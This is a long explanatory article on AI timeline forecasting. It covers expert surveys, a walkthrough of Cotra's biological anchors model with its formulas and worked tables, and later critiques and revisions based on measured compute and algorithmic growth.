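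The respondents' forecasts for narrower tasks give another reason for doubt. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and respondents thought all but six had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. For the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022, the median date moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the dates moved later. Over the same period, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Of the 18 tasks that the team compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023, although the date for HLMI had moved earlier. If respondents had based their HLMI forecasts on their views about particular tasks, the two sets of dates should have moved together. It seems likelier that many answered the HLMI question from a general impression of how fast AI was advancing.

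Respondents also misjudged which abilities would come first. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Mathematics soon turned out to be much easier for AI than that order implied. Nine months after the 2023 survey closed, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

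Forecasts over shorter periods have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, though they did better than forecasters chosen for their record on geopolitical questions. An error over 18 months may not carry over to a forecast for 2047, but if respondents have underestimated progress on the questions that can already be checked, a funder has some reason to shift their longer-range forecasts earlier.

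The survey's own tasks are hard to score exactly because their definitions are strict. For instance, a fake song must fool expert listeners, and phone banking software must handle unusual requests without annoying customers more than a person would. Two reasonable judges could disagree by years about when a system first met such a standard.

Grace does not claim the dates are reliable. She argues that every AI policy already depends on someone's guess about the future, and that the guesses of well-informed people are better than unstated ones. She recommends treating the answers as rough estimates and calls for "urgent more dedicated analysis" before anyone acts on exact numbers.

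### What funders took from the surveys

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had doubted such surveys since 2016, but his 2021 essays still used them as one of several lines of evidence that transformative AI would probably arrive this century. His own median was about 2060, almost the same as the HLMI median in the 2016 survey.

The surveys were a useful check because their respondents had not simply copied the foundation's forecasts. The 352 respondents to the 2016 survey answered before Cotra had written her report, according to an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten excerpted on the wiki page *Katja Grace*.

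AI could become transformative well before it reached HLMI, which includes physical tasks such as wiring a house, so the HLMI median may be too late for a funder concerned with transformative AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts announcement of the 2023 results objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone saw either HLMI or full automation. In the survey, however, the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, but 80% within thirty years. Many researchers apparently think that the largest effects could come well after HLMI.

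The surveys also covered researchers' views of the danger, which affect the case for safety grants as much as the forecast dates do. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. These answers are guesses too, but they disproved a common claim that people who work on AI do not worry about it. A funder deciding whether AI safety was a respectable cause could rely on that finding without trusting any of the dates.

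## How did the biological anchors report arrive at a date around 2050?

Cotra's biological anchors draft split the forecast into quantities that a critic could dispute one at a time, whereas a survey respondent gives a date without showing how they reached it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the forecast the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

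The draft has four parts and runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. It grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but the conclusions are Cotra's own. Amodei later became chief executive of Anthropic. When Cotra released the draft in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the graphs by themselves.

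Cotra extended an older method. From the 1990s, forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil had estimated the computing power of the human brain and predicted that human-level AI would arrive roughly when a machine that powerful cost a few thousand dollars. Their dates mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan that these forecasts had left out the computation needed to find the right program. A computer that could run a brain is no use without that program, and finding it by training takes far more computation than running it.

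### The basic calculation

Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a single "transformative model", one whose copies would together meet her test of tenfold faster growth. In simplified form, that happens in the first year *t* in which

*S*(*t*) × *P*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*t*)

*S* is the number of dollars a developer will spend on computation for its largest training run, *P* is the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations) that a dollar buys, and *R* is the number of FLOP that training requires. The left side rises as developers grow more willing to spend and chips get cheaper. The right side falls as researchers find more efficient algorithms:

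*R*(*t*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−(*t* − 2025)/*h*</sup>, but never less than *R*<sub>0</sub> ÷ 10<sup>*c*</sup>

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the requirement with the algorithms of 2020, *h* is the number of years better algorithms take to halve it, and *c* limits the total improvement. The spreadsheet starts in 2025 because Cotra expected spending to rise unusually fast before then and more slowly afterwards.

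The hardest quantity to estimate is *R*<sub>0</sub>. Cotra could not measure it directly because nobody had trained a transformative model, so she based her estimates on biology, where evolution and childhood learning had already produced human intelligence.

### The computing power of a brain

The biological anchors report started from a 2020 report in which Carlsmith asked what hardware could run the brain's "software" at human speed, supposing that someone already had the software. He used four methods: adding up the computation needed to imitate the brain's known mechanisms, scaling up from parts such as the retina that computers can already imitate, deriving an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and considering how much information its cells can send one another. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough.

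The argument from mechanisms is the easiest to follow. A brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between its cells, and a signal crosses each one about once a second. If imitating each signal takes between one and ten FLOP, the total is around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. This sum ignores any complicated work inside the cells, but a brain has about a thousand synapses for every cell, so the work inside a cell would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a signal at a synapse before it dominated the total. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible. Cotra accepted the estimate but told Filan that it was uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and that other people might reasonably disagree.

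She then made two adjustments. A transformative model might not need every human ability, which could reduce the computation required by a factor of ten. But human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. Cameras are bulkier than eyes and cost more to make, and solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves but are much more expensive to manufacture. Cotra increased her estimate by a factor of about a hundred to account for this. Her central estimate was therefore a model that needs ten times as much computation as a brain, or 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second.

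### Horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated the cost of training such a model as

*R*<sub>0</sub> = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is FLOP per subjective second. *D* is the number of pieces of experience the model must learn from, and *H* is the length of each piece in subjective seconds. Larger models need more experience, and Cotra took *D* to be about 1,700 × *N*<sup>0.8</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). She guessed from the proportions of existing neural networks that a transformative model would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain.

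*H* is the "effective horizon length". Training makes small changes to a model and keeps those that improve it, and the horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change helped. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. A model that answers customer service calls might need a few minutes at most. If a model spends two subjective years on a novel and gets feedback only on the finished book, its horizon is two subjective years, although a fast computer might get through them in hours.

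Cotra worked out the cost of a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds) and a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> parameters and 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives

10<sup>11</sup> × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

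At 2020 prices, that would cost about $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it. With a horizon of one second, the same model would have cost less than $100,000.

Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible for a transformative model, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. A model that transformed the economy would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have produced that ability by selecting among animals over whole lifetimes, so training it into a model might require feedback over months or years.

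She also gave several reasons why a much shorter horizon might be enough:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth.
- A developer can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together.
- Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system beat strong human players with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

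A transformative model would presumably learn some skills over seconds and others over years, so the mix of task lengths also matters. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and more than four years if it is 20%. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth, and Cotra found that people's intuitions about this explained much of their disagreement about timelines.

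### The six anchors

Cotra set up six hypotheses about *R*<sub>0</sub> rather than choosing one horizon. Each was tied to a biological quantity, and she gave each a probability distribution and a weight.

Three of the anchors assume a roughly brain-sized neural network and differ only in horizon. The short range runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium range from there to about 12 days, and the long range from there to 32 years. Their geometric midpoints are 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. With central values for every input, the medium horizon gives about 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. Cotra combined whole distributions instead of single values, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>.

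For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second by the billion seconds (32 years) that a person takes to reach peak productivity. The result, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the game StarCraft. She raised it by a factor of 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", because existing models needed far more experience than a human lifetime provides and because infants may be born with useful knowledge. A later correction for outcomes that required implausibly little compute raised the median to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

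The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, because evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains. It also assumes a long horizon, about five years on average. Cotra was sceptical, partly because nobody had produced a model that learned new video games as a person does, despite various attempts. If the number of bytes in the genome set the amount of training, such a model would have cost less than $3 million.

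The evolution anchor counts all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any time, each with the brainpower of a tiny worm (10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second), over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. The total is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Halving time (years) | Greatest possible improvement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
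| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.5 | 100-fold | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 | 100-fold | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 3 | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 2 | 1,000-fold | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2 | 10,000-fold | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2 | 100,000-fold | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | – | – | 10% |

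Before weighting the anchors, Cotra lowered the probability that a transformative model would need little computation to train. If it needed no more than AlphaStar, which had cost about $1 million to train, some company would surely have built one. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10<sup>27</sup>. The change removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and very little from the rest.

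Cotra chose the weights by judgment, starting with the hypotheses that require the most compute. She thought it 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. She gave the medium horizon the largest weight because several of the shortcuts together could plausibly cut a horizon of months to hours or days. The weights depend more on intuition than the rest of the calculation does, and she wrote that other people's weights might reasonably differ.

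### The 10% for none of the above

The last row of the table covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Existing training methods might get stuck before finding a transformative model, however long they ran. The brain might also do far more computation than Carlsmith estimated, or a model might need far more experience for each parameter.

Cotra could see a case for 25% here but not for 50%. Training AlphaStar took less computation than all the world's animals had performed in one second of evolutionary history. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. Evolution was also inefficient, because populations were much larger than the search for intelligence required and luck often decided which animals survived. Finally, the evolution anchor allows for a training run almost 20 orders of magnitude larger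 than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. Most experts who doubted that machine learning would lead to transformative AI were not imagining anything so large, so their doubts were weak evidence about whether it would work.

Cotra could not use the anchors to estimate how much computation this remaining case would need. She assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive before 2100, an assumption she described as somewhat conservative. Her probability of transformative AI this century therefore could not exceed 90%, however cheap computing became.

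### Algorithms, prices and spending

Cotra did much less work on the other three inputs. For algorithms, she relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained several image classifiers and found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 model had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years, because researchers can work directly on an image classification benchmark but cannot measure progress toward a transformative model that does not exist. She also assumed less improvement for the anchors that required less computation, reasoning that a method already close to human efficiency has less room to improve.

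Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every two and a half years, up to a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Computing prices had recently fallen more slowly than that, but had fallen faster in earlier decades. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips designed for AI, and possibly further gains later from new technologies such as optical computing.

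For spending, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She estimated that in 2040 a company that thought it could train a transformative model might spend about $100 billion on computation for the final run, after allowing for salaries, data and smaller experiments. She based this on the largest technology companies, which each had $50–100 billion or more in cash and might borrow several times as much. Spending would therefore double about every two years between 2025 and 2040. She capped spending on a run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

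### One anchor worked by hand

The medium-horizon anchor is a good example because it has the largest weight. Its median requirement is 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, which would cost $75 quadrillion at the assumed 2025 price, hundreds of times the world's annual economic output.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | $1 billion | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> |
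| 2035 | 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $32 billion | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 9.4 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 2044 | 7.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $427 billion | 3.3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 2045 | 1.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

In the first ten years, the price of computation halves four times and spending doubles five times, so a developer can afford 2<sup>9</sup>, or about 500, times as much computation. Better algorithms cut the requirement 32-fold over the same period. Spending reaches its cap of 1% of American GDP (taken as $21 trillion in 2020) by about 2043, then grows by only 3% a year. In 2045 the requirement reaches its floor of 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>, and the amount a developer can afford exceeds it for the first time.

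Hadshar lists a doubling time for spending of two and a half years instead of two, which would move the date to 2046. A thousandfold error in the requirement would matter much more. If the requirement were 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> instead of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>, and algorithms could still improve only 1,000-fold, the date would be about 2067.

### The mixture

The same calculation gives a date for the median of each anchor. But each anchor is a wide distribution, so some of its probability falls much earlier than that date and some much later. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the weighted sum

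Pr(affordable by *t*) = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* × Pr(*R<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) ≤ *S*(*t*) × *P*(*t*))

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of anchor *i*.

Cotra's distributions have irregular shapes. As a simplification, suppose that each anchor is a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of three. Her other inputs then give these results:

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement affordable in | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2050 |
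|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2029 | 80% | 98% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 2037 | 46% | 87% |
| Genome | 10% | 2045 | 18% | 67% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 2045 | 14% | 61% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 2063 | 1% | 26% |
| Evolution | 10% | 2078 | under 1% | 5% |
| None of these | 10% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | | 19% | 52% |

The total passes 50% in 2049. Cotra's own figures are close to these. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique that quotes the report's final part, gives her best guess for 2036 as 18%. Hadshar reports that her model gives about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

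Almost half of the 19% chance by 2036 comes from the short-horizon anchor, which has a fifth of the weight. The chance would be 46% for someone certain that a short horizon was enough and 1% for someone certain that a long one was needed. For a funder concerned with the chance of early arrival, the most important question in the report was therefore how much a model could learn from quick feedback.

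Cotra's stated median was 2050, but her model reaches 50% in 2052. Epoch AI explains that she rounded the date to avoid suggesting too much precision. Other accounts of the same forecast give different dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives 2052, and Karnofsky wrote "~50%" by 2055. A commenter on the critique of Karnofsky read the spreadsheet as giving 2053, perhaps by taking the first full year above 50%.

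The rounding is trivial beside the range that she considered defensible:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

These are the most extreme forecasts that Cotra could imagine someone reasonably holding, not the ends of a formal confidence interval. Their probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 differ by a factor of more than 20.

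### What Cotra left out and what she trusted least

Cotra used the date when enough computation would become affordable as a stand-in for the date of transformative AI. She told Filan that the real date could be later if developers had the computing power but lacked suitable training data or simulated environments. It could be earlier if several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, transformed the economy before any single model could. She thought that omissions like these added considerable uncertainty, but less than there already was within her forecasting model, where the estimates of training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

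Cotra did not expect the model's omissions to cancel out in every period. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays. She thought it understated the chance in the long term, because researchers would probably have found routes by then that did not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

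The model also keeps the weights on the three horizons fixed over time. Cotra expected researchers to get better at training models with quick feedback, making a horizon of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would gradually shift probability toward shorter horizons. That shift would raise the forecasts for those years.

Horizon length was the most uncertain input, but Cotra thought hardware prices were the easiest to improve. She described them as the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken". The semiconductor industry publishes detailed forecasts, and she had neither read them nor interviewed a hardware expert on the question. She considered her price forecast fairly solid until about 2040 and much less reliable after that, a period that includes the model's median of 2052.

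Cotra spent even less time on algorithms than on her other main inputs, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the measured rate of progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that most of her effort went into estimating the computation required in 2020. But prices, spending and algorithms determine how soon a developer can afford to meet that requirement. In the worked example, a developer in 2025 can afford less than a ten-millionth of the computation the medium-horizon anchor requires, and those three trends have to make up the difference.

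## What did biological anchors get wrong, and did its critics see it?

Cotra's forecasts for spending and hardware prices held up well over the next five years, but algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed, so her median of 2050 now looks too late. By 2022, several critics had already said it was too late, though most of them gave other reasons.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no estimate of this kind could work. He wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters who had tried the same approach.

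One of those forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec, estimated in 1988 from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. He predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would run that fast and AI would reach human level. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky argued that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first of these. Cotra had fixed one of Moravec's mistakes by counting the computing power used in training, but in Yudkowsky's view she still could not know how much AI would take with the knowledge researchers would have in 2040.

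He also argued that someone who really understood intelligence could build it with fewer operations than a brain performs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain recognising a face has time for only about 100 steps in a row and must do a vast number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate this by working through the operations one after another, and it can also run long sequences of steps that the brain has no time for. The brain also uses about half a million times as much energy as the physical minimum for its computation. Astral Codex Ten quotes his comparison with electricity: a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that to date human-level AI to the year when computers could draw 20 watts.

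These arguments mostly add uncertainty in both directions. Yudkowsky went further and said Cotra's forecast was too late, because researchers would find a different approach that needed less compute long before anyone could afford the one she had modeled.

Karnofsky replied that Cotra had estimated the cost of one expensive method, without assuming that developers would keep using the methods of 2020. He argued that by the time a developer could afford the expensive method, someone would have used it or found a cheaper one, so her date was a rough upper limit. This argument requires only that the expensive method would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stall at about the level people might expect of a GPT-4.

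Karnofsky's defence makes 2050 harder to justify as a median, since a median should be earlier than an upper limit. Cotra had treated 2050 as a central estimate because she thought other considerations favoured later dates, including a general burden of proof on anyone who predicts something so extreme. Karnofsky made a similar adjustment, and his median was later, at about 2060. These adjustments had little to do with biology or computing, and making the forecasts later now looks like a mistake.

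### Can one number describe better algorithms?

Yudkowsky suggested a test of how Cotra handled algorithms. If better algorithms halve the required computation every two or three years, then 2006 techniques with about 50 times as much computing power should have been able to match any AI of 2021. That is hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks of more than a few layers.

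Mark Xu, whose answer Astral Codex Ten reprints, thought that more computing power improved each algorithm within a certain range but added little beyond it, and that new algorithms helped mainly by widening that range.

Paul Christiano's chess data fit this picture. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered much more for making the 1995 result cheaper. But software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because no practical amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 software up to it. A single halving time describes how much cheaper an old achievement has become, but it is a poor guide to when a new one will become possible, which Cotra needed to estimate.

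Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that every AI forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away, as Cotra's median did. When Matthew Barnett checked the rule against past forecasts that AI Impacts had collected, the trend line fitted it badly. The fit improved once he dropped every forecast of a date after 2100, a step he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years away. This match is too loose to show that anything was wrong with Cotra's forecast, but it is a reason for suspicion when several methods all point to a date a few decades away.

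Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judged in February 2026 that the new approach Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. Developers had mostly kept scaling up the same kind of model. The main exception came in 2024, when they began letting models do much more computation while answering a question. Alexander thought this change was too small to count as a new paradigm, but some LessWrong readers disagreed. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but the reason he gave for it has at best partial support.

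### Guessed inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the long report depended mainly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, in which case even a rerun of animal evolution eventually becomes affordable. He added, almost as an aside, that the forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander never found the main objection convincing, because every forecast assumes that some trend continues, but the forecast for algorithms turned out to be the input that mattered most.

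Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety group Apollo Research, came closest to identifying the actual error. About two years after the draft, he predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also noted that she used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved, while giving training requirements a wide distribution. This left out much of the uncertainty about those rates and made very early dates look too unlikely. His prediction is less impressive because he had two more years of data than Cotra, but that does not affect his point about uncertainty.

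Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought all discussion of timelines should start from Cotra's model. But he put much more probability than others did on transformative AI needing less than a million times the computation of 2020's largest training runs. He later recalled going through the spreadsheet, changing each input he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030.

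A simplified calculation shows how easily that can happen. Suppose a transformative model would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a million times what AlphaStar used. If prices and spending follow Cotra's forecasts, and better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, as she assumed for the short-horizon anchor, a developer could afford the model in 2032.

### Revisions by Cotra and Davidson

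In 2022, before ChatGPT launched, Cotra moved her own median forecast to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events, and she did not simply assume faster algorithmic progress.

Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI on AI research, which Cotra had left out. He used effective compute, the computation available for training multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. According to the summary on Open Philanthropy's site, he estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020.

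In the model, AI that can do part of the work of designing chips and algorithms speeds up both. The next systems then have more effective compute, so they can do more of the research, and so on. Investors also spend much more once they see what AI can earn. For software, Davidson assumed that each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so that

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)<sup>1.25</sup>

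Without any feedback, effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take ten years to increase 10,000-fold. Davidson expected that increase to take about three years.

According to Alexander, these additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The default settings of the online version gave about 2040. Some reviewers thought even that was too early. Trent Kannegieter gave Davidson five arguments for a later median, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them.

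### The measured growth rates

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data on the years since 2020, and Alexander used the comparison to find out what had gone wrong in Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they had become about three times as efficient. Total effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Alexander says they had assumed 3.6-fold.

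Alexander describes the gap between 2020's models and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, closing it takes 12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub> *g* years.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year | 29 | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 12 | 2032 |

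The table includes 2.6 because Alexander's 3.6 is probably too high. Multiplying Cotra's inputs for the medium-horizon anchor gives growth of about 2.6-fold a year from 2025 onward, and Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's model. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of computation without gains from algorithms, so he may have confused the two numbers. A rate of 2.6 leads to 2049, close to Cotra's median, whereas 3.6 leads to 2042. So Cotra and Davidson seem to have underestimated growth by more than Alexander says.

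Nobody in 2020 had data showing how fast algorithms were really improving. If efficiency triples every year, the computation required halves about every seven and a half months. The study of image classifiers gave a halving time of 16 months, and Christiano's summary of older work on six other problems gave 13 to 36 months. Even if Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged, she would have closed only about a third of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

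Alexander's explanation is that researchers improve quickly on hard problems at the frontier and slowly on old ones, where they have already found the easy gains. The image study tracked an old problem, so it understated progress at the frontier.

### The limit on algorithmic improvement

Alexander thinks correcting this one rate would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. In her model it would not, because she also limited the total improvement. Algorithms that triple in efficiency every year would reach the medium-horizon anchor's 1,000-fold limit in a little over six years. After that, developers would have to wait for cheaper chips and larger budgets.

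For the median of that anchor, raising the rate of algorithmic progress to threefold a year starting in 2025 moves the date only from 2045 to 2044. Removing the limit on that progress as well moves it to 2036. Better algorithms therefore change the date much only if Cotra was wrong about both the rate and the limit.

Cotra may well have set her limits on algorithmic progress too low. At the measured rate, algorithms would have improved about 730-fold in the six years since 2020. That is nearly all the improvement she allowed for the medium-horizon anchor, and algorithms would have passed her 100-fold limit for the short-horizon anchor in about 2024.

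Crox's result of about 2030 also depended on a second change to Davidson's model, besides the new growth rates. The growth rates alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. If so, full automation would take about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP with 2022 algorithms, far less than Davidson's 10<sup>36</sup>. Both changes together gave late 2028. The 2030 date is the average of three scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2035 and mostly allow for growth to slow.

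Alexander attributes the whole revision to Epoch's numbers, but about half of it depends on the 2.5%. Crox conceded that the true share could be 0.25% or 15%.

### One bad input, or a method that can give any date?

Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one bad input made the forecast wrong. Cotra expected progress to come from computation at a smooth, measurable rate, and it did. She roughly foresaw the boom in data centres at a time when the largest training run cost about $1 million. Her stranger anchors barely changed the forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date.

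A reply on LessWrong defended Yudkowsky's view that the method was at fault. Its author compared the report to a back-of-the-envelope estimate, such as multiplying five rough guesses to find the number of car dealerships in America. If each guess is off by a factor of two, some errors cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. This works only if every guess is roughly right. If one could be wrong by a factor of a billion, the product is useless, and averaging that guess with others of the same kind does not help. The author took the evolution anchor, which is mostly computation in worms, as a sign that Cotra's procedure for generating estimates was no longer connected to the subject.

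Yudkowsky made a related complaint about Kokotajlo's reworking. He argued that if one person can get 2030 from the model and another can get 2050, each probably has a date in mind and looks for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, but said working with the model had changed his own expectations.

Changes to the model's inputs have a much larger effect when they all push the date in the same direction than when they partly cancel, as Kokotajlo's 2030 and Cotra's own range of 2040 to 2090 show. A test Alexander ran in 2022 seems to show that the model hardly responds to its inputs. He changed the weights on the anchors, cut the maximum spending to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in chip prices and sped up algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, according to Astral Codex Ten, but some of these changes push the date earlier and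 others later, so their effects largely cancelled out.

The method was therefore flexible enough to support almost any date this century, but some of its parts were much better than others. Forecasters could check its assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms against data, and the model improved once they did. They still cannot check how much computation a transformative model needs, which Cotra estimated using the biological anchors. Kokotajlo replaced the anchors with his own judgment, and Crox worked from the share of research that AI could already do. Both kept Cotra's comparison of the computation developers can afford with the computation training requires, and both arrived at 2030 without using the anchors.

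### Where AI stands on Cotra's scale

If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would have risen from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020 to roughly 10<sup>29</sup> by the end of 2026, measured in terms of 2020's algorithms. It would have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10<sup>28</sup> in about 2025, without AI transforming the economy, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight. At the same pace, the short-horizon median of 10<sup>31</sup> is about two years away and the medium-horizon median is about five years away.

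Tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and where Cotra now works, provide some indirect evidence about how quickly a model must get feedback to learn. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

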